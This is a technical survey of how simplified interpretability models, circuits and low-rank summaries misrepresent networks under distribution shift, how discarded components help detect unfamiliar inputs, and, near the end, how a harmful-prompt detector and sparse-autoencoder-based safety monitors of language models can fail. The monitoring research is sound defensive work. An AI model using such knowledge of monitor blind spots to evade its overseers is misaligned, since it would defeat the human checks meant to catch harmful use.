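An attention head controls how much each token's representation draws on the tokens before it. The head computes two vectors for every token, a query and a key. It scores an earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions.

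Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified this computation as follows:

1. Run the trained network on 1,000 training sequences and record the keys and queries.
2. Put them all in one table and find its main directions with singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA.
3. Project every key and query onto the top k directions, including those from new inputs.
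4. Compute the attention weights from the projected vectors and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The result is a working network, so the researchers could compare its predictions with the original's on any input.

A small example shows how a bad projection can go unnoticed. Suppose keys and queries have two numbers each, and the first varies more. The query is (2, 1) and the correct token's key is also (2, 1), which gives a score of 5. If the only other token has the key (−2, 1), its score is −3, and the correct token gets 99.97% of the attention. Keeping only the first number changes the scores to 4 and −4, which leaves the attention weights the same. But if the other token's key is (2, −1), the original scores are 5 and 3, and the correct token gets 88%. After the projection, both tokens score 4 and get 50% each. If the other tokens in the training data all have keys like (−2,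 1), testing the projection on that data won't reveal this error.

### Balanced brackets

Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. After "( [ ] {", for example, if a closing bracket comes next, it must be "}".

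The trained network seemed to work much like an existing human-written algorithm for this task. Its first layer computed the nesting depth of each position, and its second layer looked for the most recent opening bracket at the right depth. The researchers simplified the second layer's 32-dimensional keys and queries. They scored predictions of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

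The original network was perfect on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with other bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. After the researchers cut the keys and queries to four dimensions, the simplified network still made almost all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

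The familiar patterns were also short, at most 30 symbols, so length could explain part of the gap. But the simplified networks also attended to the wrong positions in new patterns of up to 32 symbols.

Even the eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original often succeeded. When the original made a mistake at a shallower depth, both versions tended to attend to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow, but beyond depth 10 their mistakes no longer matched. In a second training run, the simplified version often attended to brackets four levels too shallow at depths above 15.

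These errors suggest that the projection removed information needed to tell depths apart. One of the main directions recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which gives only a coarse clue to where its partner is and cannot distinguish depth 10 from depth 12. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the keys and queries for deeper strings, the new depths lay roughly where expected but were poorly separated. The researchers suggest that the network may use additional directions for these depths, which an SVD of shallower strings would drop. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres, instead of projecting it, also worked worse on new patterns and depths.

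The researchers also tried a simplification that did not depend on any data, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original on familiar and new patterns and was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In many of these deeper cases, the original gave the correct bracket the most attention, but attention to other brackets interfered. In the two-number example, this change would raise the correct token's share from 88% to 100%. This simplification therefore overestimated the network's performance on deeper strings, while the other simplification of this layer underestimated it.

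### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the network's prediction stayed the same, looking only at characters that the original network predicted correctly. The prediction stayed the same more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the gap was statistically significant however many dimensions they kept.

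The gap was largest for characters in words that had already appeared in the function, such as a variable's name. Simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. This head seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Its minor directions apparently matter more in unfamiliar languages. Unlike with the bracket network, a researcher who checked this head on Java would have had some warning, because 75% is already poor agreement.

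The gaps were smaller for other predictions. Predicting spaces and Java keywords depends mostly on nearby characters, so a small error in attention matters less. There was also no clear gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because the surrounding code helps predict which bracket comes next. On a task of translating instructions into commands, the researchers found no gap for new combinations with the verb "jump" and a small one for longer sequences.

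These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part of each at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole mechanism at once could produce larger departures from the original networks' behavior.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

When we project onto the main directions, we assume that the network relies most on the features that vary most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built a case where this is false. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned both perfectly, and each answer counted equally in training.

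The easy feature nevertheless dominated the last layer before the output, where it explained over 50% of the variance, compared with about 5% for the hard feature (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still got every easy answer right, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard ones. Removing the top components instead harmed the hard feature less than the easy one.

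The network can use a weak feature fully because later weights can compensate for its small size. A tenfold difference in variance is about a 3.2-fold difference in standard deviation, so a weight 3.2 times as large gives the hard feature the same influence on the output. The researchers confirmed that both features mattered by pushing the representation along each feature's direction. Each push flipped the answers for that feature without changing the other's, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

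Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons for the imbalance between easy and hard features. Networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of inputs relevant to it.

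Rarity had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, even though the networks learned both perfectly. This matters under distribution shift because a feature that is rare in training may be common in deployment. Sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because they are trained to minimise reconstruction error, which favours high-variance features.

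The bias does not always favour the easy feature. ResNets trained to identify an object's colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour faster. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. So the minor directions may hold features the network needs, but these are not necessarily the complicated ones.

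### Pruned image networks

Pruning relies on a similar assumption about weights. It sets the smallest ones to zero so that a network needs less computation to run, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of directions in its representations. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning. They also tested quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely.

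The table gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and the number of test images for which the 30 networks' most common label changed.

| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
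| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

The effects of mild compression may be mostly noise. With a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, which is close to the counts for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changes the calculation, yet the predicted label changed for about 2,000 images, so the network was probably nearly undecided on many of them. Heavy pruning had a much clearer effect. Removing 70% of the weights affected more than a third of the classes, although it lowered accuracy by less than two points.

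The images whose predicted labels changed were harder than average even for uncompressed networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label in the dataset, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the lost accuracy may not matter. On photographs of celebrities, pruning disproportionately affected images with attributes that were uncommon in the data.

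Pruning also made networks more sensitive to shift. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy, in relative terms, by about 5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 8% on artificially brightened ones, and 40% on ones with shot noise, a kind of random speckle. As with the bracket networks, the loss on familiar data gave little indication of how much larger the loss would be on shifted data.

### Would broader data close the gap?

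A projection might stay faithful if researchers computed it from a wider range of inputs. Friedman and colleagues accept that this would help in some cases. For example, their plots suggest that clustering would work better on deeply nested brackets if the data used to find the clusters included them.

Whether broader data help depends on why the projection dropped a direction. If a direction has variance 0.01 in the old data and 1 in the new data, its variance in an equal mixture of the two is about 0.5, so it may well rank among the top components. But a direction with variance 0.05 in both datasets also has variance 0.05 in the mixture, and the projection still drops it.

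The easy-and-hard experiment is an example of the latter. The data already included both values of both features, and the distribution did not shift, but two components still lost the hard feature. The remedy there is to keep more components or to choose them by something other than variance. Broader data also can't fix a simplification that uses no data, such as giving all the attention to one token. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour in a new setting may not have any examples from it.

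### Tests on large language models

Studies of larger models have mostly tested circuits instead of projections. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when the researcher disables everything else. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component disabled.

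Rai and colleagues made several versions of each task, found a circuit from one version, and tested it on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

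They also tested the effect of broader data by finding circuits in Llama-3.1-8B from arithmetic prompts, box prompts or an equal mixture. Each circuit used 5% of the model's connections:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixture produced a circuit that worked on both tasks, but it was mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, with only 2% of its connections in neither. This gives little reason to expect it to work on a third task that wasn't in the data.

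Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found from inputs in different frequency bands. Their connections differed, but they transferred broadly between bands. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence about whether they will transfer. This does not overturn the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found, because they measured transfer directly. Moving a question from the first object to the eighth may be a bigger change than moving between frequency bands.

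It may be better to choose directions by testing what they do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model says whether a price lies between two bounds, so it has to work out intermediate facts, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. To find a subspace that holds such a fact, the researchers took the part of one prompt's representation that lay inside a candidate subspace and inserted it into another prompt's representation. They adjusted the subspace until the model's answers changed as they would if only that fact had changed.

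The researchers then used the subspace to predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly. They replaced the subspace values for several familiar prompts with those from the new prompt and checked whether the model gave the same answer it had given to the new prompt. If it did, the model was probably solving the new prompt by its usual method, and they predicted that its answer was right.

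This gave the best predictions on 8 of 10 shifted tests, which included changes of language, wording and spelling. In the price task, changing the currency format lowered its AUROC only from 0.91 to 0.86, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The probe had looked better on familiar prompts, so choosing a method based on those prompts would have meant choosing the one that did worse after the shift.

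The method requires researchers to know roughly how the model solves the task. On unshifted exam questions from many subjects, where they knew little more than that the questions were multiple-choice, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence. The results support choosing directions by their effect on the answer, but Huang and colleagues did not test how much worse the same number of top principal components would have done.

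### Predicting behaviour from familiar inputs

Parts of a network can also help predict its behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring that the brackets also nest properly. All the networks learned the training task almost perfectly, but they gave different answers for strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers but does not nest.

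Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings, but only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

For networks left out of the fitting, the presence of such a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the training settings alone, such as the number of layers. But for a combination of settings absent from the fitting data, the AUROC was 0.54 for the settings, close to guessing, and 0.73 for the attention heads. Internal measurements were therefore most useful when the fitting data contained no similar networks.

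Li and colleagues then replaced the attention weights with uniform ones to test whether the heads caused the behaviour. Networks with heads that consistently attended to positions breaking the nesting rule followed the rule less often after this change. Networks with heads whose focus depended on the last bracket followed it more often. Both types of head predicted that a network would follow the rule, but the second type made it do so less often.

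Huang and colleagues found that causal features were the best predictors, but they were predicting which answers a single model would get right. Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks would follow a rule. Both results can hold, because a feature can be common in networks that learned a rule without helping any of them apply it.

Removing the attention patterns also reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed behaviour on new strings substantially. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unnecessary on familiar data may therefore matter a great deal after a shift, as the discarded dimensions did in Friedman and colleagues' bracket network.

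Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used circuits to predict how 48 image classifiers would rank by accuracy on shifted data. They found a circuit for each class in different image styles, such as photographs and sketches. They scored each classifier by the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. On PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard methods that compare activations.

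Such methods can miss differences that lie in minor directions. In experiments that Lampinen and colleagues reviewed in 2025, a network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with enough sampled styles, their method recovers the true ranking. But the proof assumes that the sampled styles come from the same distribution as those in deployment. It also assumes that classifiers with better accuracy under shift score higher on average, which they checked on three datasets but did not derive.

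## Can the discarded components reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

An unfamiliar input can look ordinary in a low-rank summary. An engineer who still has the full representation can check how much of it the summary leaves out, and a large discarded component often means that the input is unlike the training data. Detectors built on this idea work well on inputs that differ greatly from the training data, but much less well on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble it.

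### Reconstruction error

Detection by reconstruction error starts with the top k principal components of the training representations. The detector projects each new representation x onto them and measures what is left:

score = length of (x − projection of x)

If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Suppose a representation has three numbers, and the training data lie close to the plane where the third number is 0. With k = 2, PCA finds that plane. The inputs (3, 4, 0.1) and (3, 4, 5) both become (3, 4, 0) after projection, so a classifier that receives only the summary must give them the same answer. Their discarded components have lengths 0.1 and 5. If 95% of the training data have discarded components shorter than 0.2, the detector passes the first input and flags the second.

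This score can reveal a shift that doesn't show up in the summary. In Johansson and colleagues' example, two numbers have opposite signs in training and the same sign in deployment. The top principal component of the training data is the difference between the numbers, and the discarded component depends on their sum. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1 and are spread evenly over the combinations each setting allows, the average squared length of the discarded component is 1/12 in training and 7/12 in deployment. An engineer could notice this sevenfold rise without labels.

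### Two statistics for a chemical plant

Chemical engineers used this method long before researchers applied it to neural networks. *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, a paper on quality control, was published in 1979. *Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance* (Kresta, Macgregor and Marlin, 1991) describes plants whose computers recorded hundreds or thousands of measurements every few seconds while operators watched only a few.

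MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, explain why checking each measurement separately is not enough. In their example, two measures of product quality have a correlation of −0.94, so one is normally high when the other is low. A customer complains about a batch for which both values are within their usual limits but their combination is abnormal.

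Their solution is to fit principal components to data from normal operation and track two statistics:

- T² is the sum, over the retained directions, of the squared coordinate divided by its training variance.
- Q, also called the squared prediction error, is the squared length of the discarded component.

If the two retained directions in the three-number example have variances of 9 and 16, the statistics are:

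| Input | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0.1) | 2 | 0.01 |
| (3, 4, 5) | 2 | 25 |
| (30, 4, 0.1) | 101 | 0.01 |

T² misses the second input and Q misses the third, so engineers need both. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes T² as monitoring variation within known operating bounds and Q as indicating new events that break the usual correlations.

Including every direction in T² would make Q unnecessary, but MacGregor and Kourti advise against it because the last components mostly contain noise. If a direction has a variance of 0.000001, a deviation of 0.01 along it adds 100 to T² and sets off an alarm, although it hardly changes the measurements.

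Engineers still build on these methods. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) used PCA-based monitoring in a simulated acetone plant where language-model agents respond to faults. Without the agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models tested, agents whose actions passed a validation step reduced the stops to between 5 and 8. The study compares ways of checking the agents' actions, so it does not show how much the monitoring contributed.

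### Directions that a layer ignores

A neural network can discard directions without anyone applying PCA. Many layers output fewer numbers than they receive, so some changes to their input have no effect on their output. These changes make up the layer's null space. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that adding any amount of noise in the null space leaves the network's answer unchanged. In one of their examples, the network gives the same output for an image covered in noise as for the original.

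Their score compares the part of the representation that the layer uses with the whole:

score = (length of the part outside the null space) / (length of x)

The score is the length of the part of an input vector that a layer uses, divided by the length of the whole vector. If the layer uses only the first two of three numbers, the score is almost 1 for (3, 4, 0.1) and about 0.71 for (3, 4, 5). A low score is a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. Unlike PCA, this method uses the layer's weights to choose which directions to discard, so it can discard directions in which the training data vary a lot.

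Cook and colleagues added the score to the training objective of a small classifier, which received features from a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the classifier on five of the ten classes and treated the other five as unfamiliar, repeating this for all 252 ways of choosing the five. Adding the score barely changed classification accuracy. The detector performed better than several standard ones but worse than three that compare each new input with individual training examples.

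### Adding a "none of the above" class

The discarded component doesn't show which class an input resembles. A classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into class probabilities, do show this, but they miss changes that the last layer ignores. Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines the two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, compute it as follows:

1. Find the top principal directions of the training representations, and measure the length of a new input's discarded component.
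2. Multiply this length by a constant α, chosen so that its average on the training data equals the average of the largest logit.
3. Treat the result as the logit of an extra class, and convert all the logits into probabilities.

The probability of the extra class is the score:

e^(α × discarded length) / (sum of e^logit over the real classes + e^(α × discarded length))

Suppose there are three classes with logits of 6, 1 and 0, and α is 1. If the discarded part has length 0.1, the score is 0.3%, and if it has length 5, the score is 27%. For a less confident prediction, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a length of 5 gives a score of 93%.

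Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using four sets of images from outside its 1,000 classes. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs, Texture contains surface patterns, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fool classifiers. The energy score uses only the logits. The figures are AUROCs:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Texture | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
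|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded length only | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Energy score | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| ViM | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every dataset. Its gains varied with how unusual the discarded components were. Their average length was 8.16 on Texture and 4.65 on iNaturalist, where two detectors that don't use the discarded component beat ViM. On a vision transformer trained on a much larger set of classes, ViM's average was 0.96 and the energy score's was 0.95, so the discarded component added little.

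ViM does not need to reduce features to only a few directions. For BiT, Wang and colleagues kept 1,000, and the results changed little when they varied this number widely.

### Why Mahalanobis detectors work

Another popular detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the nearest class:

squared distance = sum over all directions of (coordinate² / variance)

Here the coordinates are measured from the centre of that class. This is the T² statistic with no directions removed, which MacGregor and Kourti warn against. In the three-number example, with a variance of 0.01 in the third direction and the class centred at zero, the squared distance is 3 for (3, 4, 0.1) and 2,502 for (3, 4, 5). The ordinary squared distances are 25.01 and 50.

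Researchers originally explained the detector's success by its similarity to a classifier: an input far from every class should be hard to classify. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that this explanation was mostly wrong. They took the 512-number representations of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, split the principal components into two groups, and tested each group on classifying CIFAR-10 images and on detecting photographs of house numbers:

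| Components used | Classification accuracy (%) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1 | 0.939 |
| Top 9 | 94.1 | 0.881 |
| Other 503 | 20.5 | 0.941 |

The 503 minor directions detected unfamiliar images as well as the full representation did, even though they were almost useless for classification, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. The nine major directions were enough for classification but were worse at detecting unfamiliar images. A version of the detector that ignored the classes and used one centre for all the data also reached 0.939.

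This suggests that a Mahalanobis detector and one based on class probabilities rely on different evidence, so combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with small photographs from other classes as the unfamiliar images. ODIN, which uses class probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.852. The Mahalanobis detector with one centre had 0.976, and the two combined had 0.989.

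The warning from process monitoring still applies when the variance estimates are poor. Dividing by a direction's small variance helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they move along that direction, but it causes false alarms if the estimate is small only because there was too little data.

### Recent benchmarks

Medical images provide a test of whether small variances help. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) compared nine detectors on images that differed from the training data in ways such as scanner, cancer type or patient age. Two of the detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each representation and then approximately rebuilds it. The discarded component is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. One detector uses the length of this component, and the other, MaRS, divides each of its squared coordinates by that coordinate's variance in the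 training data.

The last column below gives the miss rate, the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Papers usually call this FPR95. The results are averages over five tests:

| Detector | AUROC | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.574 | 81.1 |
| Autoencoder, plain length | 0.816 | 50.7 |
| PCA, plain length | 0.850 | 45.3 |
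| Mahalanobis++ | 0.853 | 43.6 |
| Autoencoder, divided by variance (MaRS) | 0.860 | 42.7 |

Dividing by the variance helped the autoencoder considerably, but MaRS was only slightly better than Mahalanobis++, a recent variant of the Mahalanobis detector. Di Salvo and colleagues found that over 90% of the familiar images' reconstruction error lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Unfamiliar images stood out from familiar ones 1.64 times as much in the remaining directions as in those. The three detectors that rely on class scores, including ViM, did badly on average. On skin images, no detector had an AUROC above 0.60.

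Mahalanobis++ scales every representation to the same length before measuring distances. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows why this matters: the original score depends strongly on the length of the representation, so it misses unfamiliar images whose representations are short. Two other papers compare the methods on networks trained on ImageNet. *MahaVar* (2026) averages over five sets of unfamiliar images, and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) averages over many networks on NINCO, a set that its creators checked for images of ImageNet classes. The figures are miss rates, in percent:

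| Test | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, five sets | 57.7 | 83.9 | 45.1 |
| Swin-B (a vision transformer), five sets | 55.8 | 56.3 | 48.3 |
| Many networks, NINCO | 51.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of detector. On NINCO, ViM's miss rate was 30.9% with one vision transformer and 71.4% with another.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. Because these images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in source or style.

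In a test of 21 detectors on eight classifiers, Mahalanobis++ or a close variant had the lowest miss rate on six of the classifiers, and ViM had the lowest on one. But the best combination of detector and classifier missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. With a single classifier, the best detector for each dataset missed 16.9% of the NINCO images and 65.0% of the new set.

The information needed to detect these images may still be present. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, comparing each image with the names of ImageNet classes and other possible classes. The best of these models missed about 51% of the unfamiliar images when a language model generated the other names, but only 6% when given the correct names of the unfamiliar classes. The 6% figure shows that the representation separated most of these images from the familiar classes along directions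 that the other detectors did not pick out, although this error rate is not achievable in practice.

### Harmful prompts and a single angle

Unfamiliarity can also serve as a stand-in for harm. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) describes a detector for harmful requests to language models that learns only from safe ones. It takes the representation of the last token of 200 safe prompts and finds their top principal component. For each new prompt, it measures the angle between the representation and that direction:

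angle = arccos(coordinate along the direction / length of the representation)

The angle to the reference direction depends on the discarded component as well as the retained one. If the reference direction is the first axis, (3, 4, 0) is at 53 degrees to it and (3, 4, 12) is at 77 degrees, although both have a coordinate of 3 along that axis. The detector flags prompts whose angles are far above or below the safe average.

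Llorente-Saguer tested six small models from two Qwen families. The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 for telling 520 harmful prompts from 520 ordinary safe ones, and 1.000 for telling the harmful prompts from 250 harmless ones that sound aggressive. The scores changed little in versions of the models whose ability to refuse requests had been removed.

Not all results support using minor directions. Adding a second, third or fourth reference direction lowered the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063. In another test, detection was best with only the ten directions in which safe prompts varied most, and adding more made it worse. The useful signal was therefore mostly in the major directions, unlike in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

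The direction of the difference also varied between families. Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one family (about 104 degrees against 67 in the base model) but smaller angles in the other (78 against 104). A rule that flags large angles would have failed on the second family.

The harmful prompts had very similar angles, which Llorente-Saguer suggests may be because they share a narrow template. More varied requests could therefore be harder to detect. He chose the layer using the same harmful prompts he tested on, although the choice made a difference of less than 0.08. He did not test prompts written to evade the detector.

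False alarms would also be a problem. The reported precision implies that a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts also flags between 7% and 13% of the ordinary safe ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, even the lower rate would produce nearly 80 false alarms for every harmful prompt caught.

### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary discarded components

Some unfamiliar inputs differ only in the retained directions, as (30, 4, 0.1) does in the process-monitoring example. T² catches that input because it is far from the centre, but an unfamiliar input can also be near the centre. Suppose the training data form two tight groups around (3, 4, 0) and (−3, −4, 0). An input at (0, 0, 0) has T² and Q of exactly 0, although no training example was near it. Detectors that measure the distance to the nearest class or training example can catch it.

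The discarded component can even be misleading. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images with unexpected ink marks. The length of the discarded component gave an AUROC of about 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5, so the marked images tended to look more familiar than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.80 when the ink resembled the part of the image the classifier is supposed to examine, and 0.52 when it did not.

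Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to fool a classifier, are hard to detect too. In an early result, they stood out in the low-ranked components, but researchers traced part of this effect to a quirk of the dataset. Kamoi and Kobayashi also cite work showing that an attacker can bypass several detectors of adversarial images relatively easily.

A detector may flag an input as unfamiliar even when the model's answer is right. For example, a detector trained on adults' chest X-rays may correctly flag children's X-rays as unfamiliar even if the model still classifies them accurately.

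### Detection and transfer pull in opposite directions

Compression that makes a network's features less useful for new classes can also make inputs from those classes easier to detect. If neural collapse shrinks the features of each familiar class almost to a point, an unfamiliar input whose features land between those points is easy to detect.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared different layers of VGG-17, an image classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Stronger neural collapse correlated with better detection of unfamiliar inputs (0.77) and worse transfer to new classes (−0.60).

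They then designed a network that uses different layers for the two jobs. The first part, the encoder, has an extra training objective that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour, which works against collapse. The second part, the projector, consists of two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse. Probes for new classes use the encoder's output, and the detector uses the class scores computed after the projector. The table compares this design with ordinary training, averaged over eight datasets. It also shows how each part does at the other part's job:

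| Network | Representation | Error on new classes (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | Ordinary training | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| | Encoder | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| | Projector | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 49.4 | 97.4 |
| | Encoder | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| | Projector | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary training | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| | Encoder | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| | Projector | 63.5 | 83.2 |

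In all three networks, the encoder was better for new classes and the projector was better for detection. Error on the original classes rose only slightly, from 12.2% to 12.6% for VGG-17. But the best detector still missed 65% of the unfamiliar images, and the transformer gained little.

The extra training objective accounted for only part of the improvement. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using the other examples in the batch. Keeping it in VGG-17 raised the error on new classes from 41.9% to 52.0%. Fixing the projector's weights helped detection, as the miss rate was 74.0% when they were trainable.

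Harun and colleagues detected unfamiliar inputs with the energy score, which doesn't use the discarded component, so the trade-off may differ for detectors that do. Collapse could help those detectors by leaving the training data with almost no variation outside a few directions, which would make any movement outside them easy to detect. It could also hurt them if the network learns to map unfamiliar images onto the same few directions, because the discarded component would then be small for every input.

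## Do compressed activations lose the signals that safety monitors need?

A safety monitor can read a language model's activations for signs of trouble, such as a user seeking help to cause harm. Sparse autoencoders rewrite these activations as a few dictionary entries. In most published comparisons, monitors built on those entries have transferred to new kinds of prompts no better than plain linear probes on the full activations, and often worse, although they had looked promising for this purpose. In the most direct test, the information that sparse autoencoders discard added almost nothing to detection on familiar prompts and noticeably more on unfamiliar ones, but that test covers only one model and one task.

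### How a sparse autoencoder loses information

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the representation into a long list of scores, one for each dictionary entry.
2. The SAE keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction.

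Training adjusts the SAE's encoder and dictionary together to make the reconstructions close to the originals. It does not specify what the dictionary entries mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the text that gives an entry a high score.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1. In this simplified SAE, an entry's score is the input's coordinate along its direction. The input (3, 4.5) gets scores of 3, 4.5 and 5.4, so the SAE keeps only the 5.4 and rebuilds the input as (3.24, 4.32), discarding a component of length 0.3. The input (4, −3) gets scores of 4, −3 and 0 and is rebuilt as (4, 0). The discarded component has length 3 because no entry points in nearly the same direction as the input.

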